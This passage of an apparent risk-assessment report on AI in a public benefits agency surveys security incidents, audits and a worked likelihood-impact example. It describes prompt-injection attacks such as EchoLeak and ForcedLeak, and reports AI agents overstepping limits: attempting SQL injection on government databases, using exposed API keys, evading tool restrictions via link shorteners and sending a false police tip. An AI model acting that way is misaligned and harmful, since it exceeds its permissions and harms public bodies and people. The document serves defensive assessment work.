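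Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours". The pipelines were honeypots, decoy servers that Sysdig had set up. At 20 hours, the attackers had only run a command that reveals which account the server uses. About five hours later, one began copying out settings that normally contain passwords and keys. Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in two days, but it thinks four probably belonged to one operator and two to another. Sysdig names no victim, and it sells software that detects this kind of attack.

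CISA's listing provides some support, but it may not be independent of Sysdig's article, because GCVE describes the evidence behind the listing as a vendor report and the CVE record links to the article. Sysdig's observations are still good evidence that attackers can act before most organisations react. No working exploit was public when the first attempt arrived, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory alone. By Sysdig's figures, the median organisation takes about 20 days to install a patch.

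If the agency had built System B with Langflow, the server would probably have held the password to the case files. An attacker who had already copied that password could still have used it after the agency installed the new version, so the agency would also have had to replace every password and key on the server and check the database logs for unusual searches.

### Malicious model files and packages

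Hugging Face and similar platforms scan model files for malicious code, but attackers can get past the scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained code for taking control of a computer. The files were in Python's Pickle format, and someone had deliberately broken them. Python runs the instructions in a Pickle file in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the broken part. The platform's scanner could not process the damaged files properly and did not flag them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test than a working attack, and it named no victims.

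Attacks on software packages have done more damage. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build process for Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. Several released versions then mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Reviewing the library's public source code would not have revealed the malicious code, because the attackers added it during the build.

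In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM is a package that passes requests to many language models, so it tends to run on machines with valuable keys. Its developers believed that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used and that the attackers had already compromised. The recruitment company Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it.

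The package index removed the LiteLLM versions within hours. An agency that waited a week before installing any update would have avoided them, but the same policy would have left it exposed to the Langflow attackers for six days. The agency needs to delay routine updates but have a quick route for security fixes, in which someone confirms that the advisory is genuine and tests the new version first. An assessor can ask when the agency installed its last ten security fixes.

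### Assistants that read outside text

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and files. The researchers' attack began with an email containing a prompt injection. They addressed the instructions to the human recipient rather than to Copilot, and Microsoft's detector did not block the email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. It put confidential text from the recipient's other documents into the web address of an image. The recipient's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker.

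Researchers disclosed the EchoLeak vulnerability. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. A customer would have found that claim hard to check, because the retrieval looks like ordinary use and the recipient does not have to click on anything.

A flaw disclosed three months later is closer to the benefits agency's situation, because the hostile text arrived through a public form. Noma Security found the flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with the customer records it holds. The researchers wrote instructions in the description field of a sales enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent collected customer records and sent them to a web address on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, which the researchers had bought for $5 after its registration lapsed.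 Noma named no victims, and Salesforce changed its controls on where agents can send data.

Salesforce's list was a restriction outside the model, but it failed because nobody had kept it up to date. If a similar list restricts System B, an assessor should check who currently owns each address on it.

A flaw can also expose documents without any attacker. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had been summarising emails marked confidential in users' own sent and draft folders, despite rules that should have excluded them. A notice about the fault appeared on a support page for staff of England's National Health Service. Microsoft blamed a coding error and said nobody had seen information they were not already allowed to see. The health service said the fault had not exposed patient information.

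Governments often buy a separate edition of AI assistants, hosted apart from the commercial one. Fixes may reach the two editions on different dates, so the agency should ask its supplier whether each disclosed flaw affected the government edition and, if so, when the supplier fixed it there.

### Official data in outside tools

Several confirmed incidents inside public bodies involved no attack. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a post-flood housing programme, including contact details and some health information. The authority first estimated that the upload affected up to 3,000 people. When the state government announced the breach in October, it said it had no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data.

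In another Australian case, a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The state's information commissioner reported in 2024 that the worker had entered sensitive details about a family, and that the finished report understated the risk to the child. The incident therefore damaged the integrity of the report as well as the confidentiality of the family's information. The commissioner also found that nearly 900 of the department's staff, about 13%, had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023, although this is not evidence that the other staff entered official data.

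According to Politico, the acting director of CISA uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified, but the uploads set off automatic security warnings.

An assessment limited to Systems A and B would not cover staff use of unapproved chatbots. A caseworker who finds System B slow could instead paste a letter into a chatbot on a private phone, where none of the agency's database rules apply. The agency can block or monitor chatbot sites on its own computers, but for private devices it has to rely on training and a usable approved tool.

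### AI agents on public data services

In 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that agents had misused public bodies' websites while carrying out other tasks. The public bodies had not installed these agents, and some learned about them only months later.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the models had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC data or systems. It also said that notifying an organisation did not mean a security incident had occurred.

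Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, announced the Education Department case on the same day. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's database of civil rights statistics through a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page for a user. In less than a minute, they tried a series of unlikely state codes, such as a negative number and an empty value, and then attempted a basic SQL injection. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

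The agents were probably not trying to break in. Their requests matched a public web-research test question that asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to students bullied because of race. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these used codes that fit the question. The label suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report.

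Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, made on two days in May and June, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attacks, which also seem to have failed. The researchers do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. They found less aggressive misuse of many other sites, including those of the White House and the Justice Department, but no case in which agents reached non-public information.

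*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes AI agents that sometimes used other people's credentials. The agents searched the web for exposed API keys, the codes that identify a program to an online service, and used them to download crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, and the researchers who found the activity said the agents had got around limits on automated access without hacking a private database.

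Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government sites. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

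*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. A filter classified the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

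According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed the tip to instructions that prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

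### Assessing public interfaces and forms

An agent that attempts an SQL injection while looking up school statistics does not fit any attacker group in Ireland's risk assessment. The assessor should add a group for automated clients with harmless goals, and should not assume that holding only public data makes a service safe. The Education Department's site held no secret data, but it still had to handle 200,000 requests.

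Public bodies often limit how many requests each internet address can make. The archive weakens this control because requests made through it reach the site from the archive's address. Blocking that address would also stop the archive from preserving the site. Storing common answers and offering the whole dataset as a single download would be better, because both reduce the load from repeated requests. Answering the question about school counsellors required as few as eight numbers, two for each of four states. An agent that could download one file would have had less reason to guess codes.

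A service can also reject impossible values before they reach the database. If it accepts only the codes of real states, it will block SQL injection in that field, as well as negative numbers and empty values. One mistyped code means little, but nine invalid codes in 40 seconds should alert staff. The assessor can send such a series to a test copy of the service and see whether anyone responds.

API keys need similar checks. A key identifies an account, not the person or program using it, so an agency cannot tell from the key alone that an agent found it on a public web page. The agency can watch for a key that is suddenly used from many addresses, and it should be able to cancel one key without shutting out everyone else.

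Forms are harder to protect because the public body wants people to use them. The false tip in Philadelphia was polite and vague, like many genuine tips. According to the Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), the filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives, but one success does not show how reliable the filter is. The benefits agency could write 300 plausible invented claims, send them through a test copy of its form and count how many reach a caseworker. It should also include genuine old claims, since a filter that blocks every invented claim may also block claims from people who write poorly or in a second language.

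The agency also has to follow an invented claim further than the police had to follow the tip, because a claim that a caseworker rejects may still enter System A's training data with the label "error". A hundred invented claims describing self-employed people who recently moved house could make System A more likely to flag real people in that group. The agency should therefore keep a claim out of the training data until it has confirmed that the claimant exists.

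Confirming a claimant's identity before the claim proceeds stops claims in the names of invented people without restricting how real claimants complete the form. Banning all automated submissions would be simpler, but it would shut out some claimants who need software to fill in forms, including people with disabilities.

Anthropic's instructions listed what the model must not do, but the list had a gap. Any agency that runs its own agents could make the same mistake. If System B became an agent, the agency should list the few actions the system may take and have the surrounding program refuse everything else.

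### How long incidents stay hidden

Incidents often become public long after they happen, and the people who discover them are not always the people responsible.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave of attacks on Ray | From September 2023 | March 2024 | A security company |
| Upload of New South Wales flood data | March 2025 | October 2025 | Not stated in the announcement described above |
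| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| SQL injection attempt on the Education Department | 17 June 2026 | 25 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic |

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fourth break-in. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others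 as serious.

That wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious break-in, though an AI model did the reviewing and could have repeatedly overlooked the same kind of case. The search counted only cases of similar or worse severity, so the milder incidents in the October report, including some on government sites, would not have counted toward the total of four. Incident counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for inclusion.

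Companies may also know about an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used the site as a message board. Outside researchers also have incomplete data. Cable and colleagues relied on records from a web archive and a URL-scanning service, so they could not see direct contact between agents and a government site, which only the site's own logs would show.

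An agency can estimate how many incidents it is missing by having two people search the same logs separately. Suppose the first finds eight cases in which System B retrieved a file it should not have, the second finds six, and four cases are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's cases. If the second person also found half of all cases, the total is 12, two more than the pair found. This estimate is probably too low, because both people are likely to notice the same obvious cases.

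### Poisoning and the limits of incident counts

An incident can prove that an attack route works. Attackers entered Ray clusters through an open port, and EchoLeak worked against a commercial product with a detector in place. An assessor who finds either weakness in System B does not need to argue that an attack is possible.

Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often attackers use a route. To estimate a rate, the assessor would need to know how many similar systems were in use and how many of those had been checked. Neither number is available for government assistants. The number of disclosures also depends on what researchers choose to study. Aim Security, Noma and Sysdig all sell security products, and a flaw in a well-known assistant brings a company more attention than a shared password in a benefits office. The number of articles about a risk is therefore a poor basis for ranking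 it, though this is no reason to doubt a flaw that the supplier has confirmed and fixed.

Some attacks would rarely be recorded. An agency can see stolen computing power on its bill, and ransomware attackers demand payment. However, a poisoned System A would stop flagging some false claims, and the agency would pay them. Even if an auditor later found the false claims, they might blame a careless caseworker or an ordinary modelling error.

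If the victims of a poisoning attack have a 5% chance of ever recognising it, the chance that 58 attacks would all go unrecognised is 0.95^58, or about 5%. An empty incident record is therefore compatible with anything from no attacks to dozens of successful ones. The assessor has to estimate the likelihood of poisoning from what an attacker would need, such as a caseworker's password, and from experiments on the agency's own data.

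### Reporting duties

Existing laws require some of these incidents to be reported. An organisation must normally report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it under the General Data Protection Regulation. NIS2 sets a similar timetable for significant incidents. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will also have to report serious incidents involving those systems, generally within 15 days. This last duty should cover System A but probably not System B.

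California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false police tip would not normally qualify. Most of these rules would not cover a failed SQL injection on a public database either. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, but few have much reason to do so.

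A public body can fill part of this gap by contract. The benefits agency could require System B's supplier to report, within a few days, any attack or unintended action that involved the agency's data or websites, whether or not it caused harm. It could also publish an address for reports from outsiders, since researchers may notice problems before the agency does. For each incident and near miss, the agency's own log should record the point of entry, the model version, how someone discovered the problem and how many systems or documents they checked. Another agency could use that last number to calculate a rate.

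## Audits and surveys of public bodies

Audits and surveys cover more of how public bodies ordinarily treat AI systems than incident records, which contain little about systems with no reported problems.

### Risk assessments that left out likelihood

In October 2023 a presidential order gave nine US agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and food supply. The agencies wrote 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. A GAO review published in December 2024 compared the assessments with six activities from federal guidance.

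| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 did so partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

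Officials prepared the assessments under a tight deadline. Most described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but only one included an estimate of how likely an attack was to succeed. Each assessment covered a whole sector, including private operators, so the results do not show how well agencies assess their own systems.

An assessment that omits likelihood is a poor guide to priorities. Suppose the benefits agency rates the theft of System A's weights and the misfiling of letters as equally serious, and can pay for only one new control. If staff misfile letters every week, while a thief would have to get past several other controls to reach the weights, the agency should probably deal with the letters first, but an assessment that records only impact would rank the two equally.

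The agencies blamed the 90-day limit and the lack of data on how their sectors used AI. GAO identified the template supplied by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as another cause, because it did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or the links between risks and mitigations.

Lack of data is a weaker excuse for omitting likelihoods, because an assessor who cannot justify a single figure can still give a range, such as 1% to 10% a year, and explain it. But including likelihoods would not have proved much, because the auditors checked whether each element was present, not whether the estimates were sound. An assessment that gave every risk a "medium" likelihood might have passed.

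DHS issued a better template in August 2024, though it did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed to close the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a government review that had paused a wider policy on infrastructure security. The president had rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due.

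### Government-wide guidance on privacy

In March 2026 GAO reported on the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on AI and privacy. GAO had convened 12 experts for three days, and they identified ten privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO set aside three challenges that the budget office could not be expected to resolve, such as gaps in the law. It found that the guidance fully addressed two of the remaining ten challenges and partly addressed the other eight.

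These ratings apply only to the guidance, not to how agencies use it. For example, the shortage of staff who can use AI while protecting privacy was one of the two challenges rated fully addressed, because the guidance encourages agencies to recruit and train such people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a separate study published a few weeks later, reports that officials at all five agencies interviewed said limited access to technical experts made it hard to buy AI.

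One partly addressed challenge was how to test a model without exposing sensitive data. If an agency cannot see a supplier's model, the budget office allows it to send evaluation data to the supplier and receive the results. GAO found no specific instructions for protecting sensitive data during such tests. Sending the data also shows the supplier the test questions, although the budget office's separate memorandum on buying AI recommends keeping data for independent evaluations inaccessible to the supplier.

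The benefits agency could avoid both problems by testing System B itself on letters from fictitious claimants. However, these letters may be tidier than real ones, and the experts warned that a model's performance is hard to judge without sensitive information. The agency could therefore run a second test on real old letters inside its own network, if the supplier can install a copy of the model there.

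The guidance also lacked best practices for agencies that develop their own AI, and it listed no tools for differential privacy. The experts recommended continuous testing by red teams but cautioned that these teams usually look for security weaknesses and may miss subtler privacy problems. A red-team report on System A therefore cannot replace a membership inference test. The budget office did not comment on the draft report.

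### What agencies can test after they buy a system

GAO's April 2026 study examined 13 AI purchases by four departments and agencies, including 44 contracts and other agreements. The purchases show how a contract can prevent an agency from checking what it has bought. GAO chose them for their variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is across government.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to acquire a generative AI tool that would help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and officials said they could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. For another tool, which assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, FEMA had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the model's outputs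 with other federal and state bodies. FEMA has since retired both tools.

The purchase most like System A was a Department of Veterans Affairs system that helps assess benefit claims. Officials told the auditors that the department's standard security wording did not sufficiently protect veterans' information, so they were drafting stronger terms. They had also struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts.

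Officials at all five agencies had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST staff said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist. Some programmes had partial solutions. Maven, a military programme that searches images for possible targets, gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, repeatedly runs the same tests on leading language models to see whether new versions are worth their higher prices. Those tests measure performance, so a new version may score higher even if it is easier to attack.

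Agencies also had no system for passing on what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that the damage-assessment model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, but they did not document what they told the supplier. Similarly, if one agency found in a security test that a supplier's assistant followed instructions hidden in letters, the next buyer might never hear of it. All four departments and agencies agreed to start collecting such lessons.

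For System B, the benefits agency should secure the right to run attack tests after the purchase and after each model change, to keep the logs, and to share the results with auditors and other public bodies. If the agency buys through an existing contract, the assessor should check whether that contract allows these terms before relying on future tests to lower the risk.

### An audit without the records it needed

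The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a US initiative that placed teams in federal agencies, officially to modernise technology and make government more efficient. The order that created it in January 2025 called for full access to agencies' unclassified records and systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, reports on an 18-month audit of the teams at six agencies. The audit examined the access given to people, not AI systems, but an auditor of System B would also have to establish which records an account can read or change.

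Four of the six agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems. The auditors could not determine whether team members could view personal information or modify data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not say which systems their teams could use.

The evidence on security controls was also incomplete. According to GAO's *DOGE* summary page, the Education Department supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members but did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that one team member had undergone a background check in 2017 but did not confirm that the result was favourable. Three agencies provided no evidence on controls.

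Several agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information to justify withholding records from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which was auditing DOGE's data practices (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also complained of an undue burden. Two agencies challenged the GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). One was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose general counsel disputed that a request from a committee's senior minority member was enough to authorise an audit. The GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information and had routinely obtained and protected similar information before.

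GAO had better access in two related audits. At the National Labor Relations Board, it read the access request forms and the board's approvals, interviewed staff about the permissions they had granted, and reviewed sign-in logs. It found no evidence that the DOGE team had used any of the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The logs would probably have recorded any sign-ins, so this is useful evidence for those dates.

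The other audit, GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), covered the bureau that makes most federal payments. GAO found that the bureau's controls were incomplete and that a team member had failed to secure information properly as a result. The bureau agreed with three of the six recommendations and had carried out none of them by September.

The auditors could neither clear the teams nor identify a specific failure at the agencies that withheld records. An assessor in that position should record the control as "not established", because marking it as met would reward the agency for withholding evidence and marking it as failed would assume an unproven fault.

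### The access an auditor needs

Auditors often need more than documents. beSpacific's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data*, which reposts press coverage, describes a dispute with the US health department. The department had supplied many documents, but the auditors were still waiting for screenshots and a walk-through meeting to corroborate them. A walk-through can show whether an account's actual access matches the access described in policy.

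The table applies this distinction to the benefits agency.

| Auditor's question | Document the agency might offer | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which files can System B open? | Access policy | The account's current permissions, exported while the auditor watches |
| Who has changed the outcomes of closed claims? | Procedure for corrections | The full ledger of changes |
| Did staff test every version of System A? | Test plan | Dated results for every version, including those that failed |
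| Does System B follow instructions in letters? | Supplier's assurance | A test copy and permission to attack it |

Checking a sample of versions may not be enough to answer the third question. If staff skipped the tests on two of last year's 12 versions, an auditor who examined three versions at random would miss both about 55% of the time. Checking all 12 takes little longer and avoids this risk.

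The agency should settle these rights before a dispute arises. It can grant the auditor access through a written agreement and require System B's supplier to grant the same access in its contract. If claimants' records are too sensitive to copy, the auditor can inspect them on the agency's premises. Even a legal right may not secure access. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the US auditors' leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues" over the previous year and a half.

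### Systems missing from the inventory

An auditor also has to know that a system exists, and public inventories can omit systems. GAO reported in March 2026 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI use cases in its inventory in June 2025. The IRS did not have to report 65 of them, more than half, publicly because they were either too sensitive or research projects.

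The auditors found that the full inventory was incomplete too, omitting several AI tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. Six months later, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a new report that found the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

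The assessor should therefore compare the benefits agency's inventory with other records. Invoices can reveal AI features in software the agency already pays for. A list of service accounts can reveal programs that read case files, and network traffic logs can show which outside AI services staff visit. The US tax inspector general's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* recommends using traffic logs to identify these services, then blocking sites where staff might disclose non-public information.

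Network logs record what staff do, but only on the agency's own network. For example, the Victorian information commissioner's count of staff who had visited ChatGPT's website does not include visits on private phones. The commissioner could still learn more about unapproved use from this count than from asking managers whether they were worried.

### The Irish survey

NCSC-IE did ask about such worries in its survey of 77 public-sector representatives. The 12 replies came from eight government departments and four agencies.

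Nine of the 12 respondents said their organisation had AI policies and some basic security controls. Eleven were concerned about shadow AI (staff using AI tools without approval), and seven of those were very concerned. Six were very concerned about risks from AI suppliers, and two about model poisoning. Seven planned to pilot new AI tools in the next 12 months, while three planned to introduce new security controls.

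The survey had 12 respondents, so each answer accounts for 8.3 percentage points. Nine bodies (75%) reported having basic controls. A fall to eight bodies (67%) in next year's survey could reflect a change at a single body, or one new official who interprets "basic" more strictly.

Even if NCSC-IE had chosen the 12 at random from a large group of public bodies, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure would run from about 43% to 95%. For the 92% who were concerned about shadow AI, it would run from about 62% to nearly 100%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of widespread concern about shadow AI than of basic controls at most public bodies.

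The respondents chose whether to reply, so they were not a random sample. Officials with policies in place may have been more willing to answer. Among all 77 people invited, the share from bodies with basic controls could be anywhere from 12% (9/77), if none of the 65 who did not reply came from such a body, to 96% (74/77), if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely.

NCSC-IE could narrow this range more by following up with non-respondents than by adding questions. If it phoned 20 of them at random and all answered, it could estimate how the majority that did not reply differs from the 12 that did. It cannot get a reliable percentage from its follow-up interviews with a selection of bodies.

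The answers also reflect what the respondents know. NCSC-IE concluded from the survey and interviews that few organisations monitor their AI systems for AI-specific problems. A body without such monitoring might be little concerned about poisoning because it has never looked for it. The ranking of concerns is useful for planning training and guidance, but it should not determine the likelihoods in a risk assessment.

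### Reasons that public bodies give for the gaps

Access to skilled staff is the most consistent problem across these audits and surveys. Six of the 12 Irish respondents named it as a challenge, while only one named budget or resources. In the US study of purchases, CISA staff reported delays because they lacked access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts. In October 2026, GAO also found workforce problems in the Defense Department's oversight of AI. Sharing specialists might help smaller public bodies. A benefits agency, for example, may need an expert in attacks on models for only a few weeks a year, which is hard to turn into a permanent job.

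Time pressure affects both assessment and purchasing. The infrastructure agencies had 90 days to do assessment work that many had never done. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs complained that a contract under standard federal rules can take two years, by which time the technology has changed. An agency that avoids this delay by using an existing contract may lose the right to test, as FEMA did.

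Public bodies also blame unclear guidance. In a 2022 review that GAO cites, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies. Thirteen of the 20 attributed this to a lack of guidance or expertise. The DHS template is the best-supported example, because most of the assessments lacked the same items as the template, but the deadline could also explain these omissions. Comparing assessments written with the old and new templates, under similar deadlines, would help separate the template's effect from the deadline's.

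Suppliers' secrecy is harder to measure. Two of the 12 Irish respondents said suppliers' processes were unclear, but others may not have asked enough to find out. Seven named data quality as a problem and seven named data protection. Both depend partly on the public body's own records and would remain problems even if the supplier were completely open.

### Comparing the evidence with attack tests

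The studies examined different things, so their percentages are not comparable. For example, one rates a piece of guidance as "partly addressed", while another records an Irish official's report of "basic controls".

| Design | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessments or guidance | Whether a document contains the required elements | The content may be poor, or staff may ignore it |
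| Case studies of purchases | How a particular problem arose | The cases do not give a rate for government as a whole |
| Audit of permissions and logs | What an account could do, or did, in a given period | It depends on complete records and access to them |
| Survey of officials | What respondents know and believe | People may be mistaken, and many may not reply |

None of these designs measures whether a system would withstand an attack, and neither does a completed control list. Attack tests have a different limitation, because testers who spend ten days on one version of System A will not discover that staff skipped the tests on the previous two versions.

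Audit offices could combine the two methods. Suppose an audit office had already rated 20 agencies that use assistants like System B. It could give the same team of testers ten days with a test copy of each assistant and have them pursue the same goals each time. The testers would not be told the agencies' ratings. If the highly rated agencies resisted the attacks no better than the others, the audit office would need to change its criteria. If they did resist better, the ratings could help it decide which of the remaining agencies to test first.

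## Combining the evidence in one assessment: a worked example

None of the US infrastructure assessments that GAO reviewed measured both likelihood and impact. The benefits agency can do so with rough numbers if it explains where they come from. Every figure about the agency in this example, including its test results, is invented and serves only to illustrate the method.

### Scope and data flows

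An official must decide whether to keep System A running and whether to open System B to all caseworkers. The assessment covers both models, the linked records on 2 million people, the accounts and programs that connect them, and System B's supplier. It excludes the tax authority's own systems and chatbots on staff members' private phones. The assessor lists these exclusions so the official does not assume someone has checked them.

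The assessor then follows one claim and one letter through the agency, asking at each step who can change the data.

| Data | Who can change it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Online claim | Any claimant | System A's input, later its training data |
| Outcome of a claim | Any caseworker's account | The next version of System A |
| Claimant's letter | Any claimant | The case file, then System B's input |
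| Income and address | Other public offices | The linked register, then both systems |
| Model-serving software | Its developers and the agency's administrators | Every score and draft |
| Language model | The supplier | Every draft |

The agency runs both models on one model-serving program, which loads finished models and answers requests from other programs. The program's account can read the whole linked register because System A needs incomes and addresses. This weakness is visible on the map before any testing, since the program scores one claim at a time but can read 2 million people's records.

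### Three threats and the evidence for them

The full assessment would cover perhaps 20 threats. Three are enough to show the method.

A claimant could send a letter with hidden instructions that make System B disclose other people's files in a draft, although System B can open only the 200 files of the caseworker using it. A thief with a caseworker's password could change the outcomes of closed claims, which are the labels that System A learns from. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the serving software and copy the linked register.

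| Threat | Evidence used | Strength of the evidence | Chance per year (invented) | Records within reach (invented) | Expected records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile letter | Tests on other assistants, disclosed flaws such as ForcedLeak, the agency's own test | Strong that it can work, weak on how often people try | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Altered labels | Retraining on a copy of the agency's data with changed labels | Strong on the effect, very weak on likelihood | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |
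| Flaw in serving software | Attacks on Ray and Langflow, breach statistics | Strong that attackers do this, moderate on likelihood | 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |

The 0.5 for the hostile letter comes from a test in which none of 40 letters worked. By the 3/n bound, that result is still consistent with a success rate of about 7% per letter. If ten hostile letters arrive in a year, the chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.93^10, or about 0.5. The estimate of 100 records is pessimistic, because the true success rate may be lower and a draft would probably quote one or two files, not all 200.

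For the software flaw, the assessor multiplies three estimates. There is a 50% chance that someone discovers a critical flaw in a given year, a 10% chance that an attacker reaches the agency's server before staff install the fix, and a 20% chance that the attacker then copies the register before anyone intervenes. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

The 0.05 for altered labels is little more than a guess, because nobody has counted such attacks. Changing a label exposes no records, but the thief can also read the 200 files that the stolen account opens, which gives 0.05 × 200 = 10.

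### How far the estimates can move

The assessor is unsure of all three estimates used to calculate the risk from the software flaw. The chance of a critical flaw could be from 10% to 100%, the chance that an attacker arrives before the fix from 2% to 25%, and the chance that the attacker copies the register from 5% to 20%. Multiplying the low values gives 0.0001, and multiplying the high values gives 0.05. The expected number of exposed records therefore ranges from 200 to 100,000 a year.

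That range spans a factor of 500, yet the software flaw ranks above the hostile letter at every point in it. The two would tie only if the flaw's likelihood fell to 0.00005, or one in 20,000 a year, so the agency can start work on the serving software without settling on a likelihood.

The ranking is less certain if the estimates for the letter also change. If three hostile letters succeeded in a year and each exposed a different caseworker's 200 files, they would expose 600 records, more than the low estimate for the flaw. The ranking also depends on System B's restricted permissions. If its account could open every file, one letter could expose up to 2 million records instead of 200.

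The chance that an attacker arrives before the fix has the widest range of the three estimates, with a high end 12.5 times the low end. The agency can narrow this range with little effort by looking up how long it took to install its last ten security fixes.

The official should also see the risk as a probability, which is harder to misread than "20,000 records a year". In most years, the flaw would expose no records. Over ten years, the chance of losing the register at least once is about 10% at the central estimate, 0.1% at the low one and 40% at the high one.

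### Harm that the count leaves out

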